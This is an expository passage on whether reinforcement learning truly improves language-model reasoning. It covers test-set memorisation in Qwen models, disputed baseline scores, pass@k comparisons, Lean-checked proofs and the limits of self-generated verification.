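In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen models' training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each problem. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. The Qwen model completed none of the problems on a newer test. Training with random rewards may therefore have helped it recall answers already in its weights.

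To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic exercises that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's performance. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

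Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object that many reported gains are measured from baseline scores that are too low. For the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Zuo and colleagues report 46.7 percent, Shao and colleagues 49.4 and Zhao and colleagues 64.2. The gain from random rewards would be about 7 points instead of 21 if it were measured from the highest of these scores. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format lowers the untrained model's score, so part of the apparent improvement comes only from adapting to the format.

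The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three explanations: clipping, memorized tests and the strength of the initial model. It calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes its training data as uncontaminated and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its choices. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

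### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even when the rewards are correct, training may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

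Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with few attempts and untrained ones did better with many, in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. They checked 25 hard school problems that an untrained model had answered correctly at least once, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

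Researchers have found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning. We would expect this from the data-processing inequality, because those answers bring in information from another set of weights.

Other results suggest that training can extend what a model is able to solve. On the new arithmetic exercises, training with correct rewards raised the model's performance above the ceiling that Wu and colleagues had estimated for the untrained model. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the original model failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues, in the case of training that follows a planned sequence of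 tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would solve every problem. A model that succeeds once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognize the right answer. If training makes that success reliable, the user no longer has to pick out the right answer. The findings of Yue and colleagues are good evidence about the training methods they tested, but neither those findings nor the non-growth law establishes a general limit.

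### Machine-checked proofs and empirical questions

Formal mathematics is the best case for a training loop without outside input. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic, so it rejects a wrong proof however often a model repeats it. A theorem prover with a built-in checker can generate its own statements, search for proofs and train on those that pass, all without outside input.

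Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early example from 2024, trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. After mathematicians translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, it solved three of the six, taking up to three days on some.

Such translations have to capture what people meant, which a proof checker cannot test. For example, Lean evaluates 3 - 5 in the natural numbers as 0, because they don't include negative numbers. A translator who overlooks this may turn a hard problem into a trivial one, and Lean will accept a proof of a statement nobody intended. A proof checker also cannot determine which theorems people will find interesting or useful.

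*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* contrasts formal fields, where axioms and proof checkers can provide the standard for judging proposals, with science, where observation and experiment have to. It also points out that models now generate proposals so easily that deciding which ones to keep is becoming the bottleneck. If the same family of models both makes and judges the proposals, scores may rise because the models increasingly agree with each other rather than because they are becoming more competent.

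Suppose a system is asked how long a drug stays in the blood. If the body breaks down the drug at a constant rate r per hour, half of it is left after (ln 2)/r hours, and a proof checker can confirm this formula. The half-life is about seven hours if r is 0.1 and about three and a half if r is 0.2, but finding the drug's actual rate requires blood samples or records of them.
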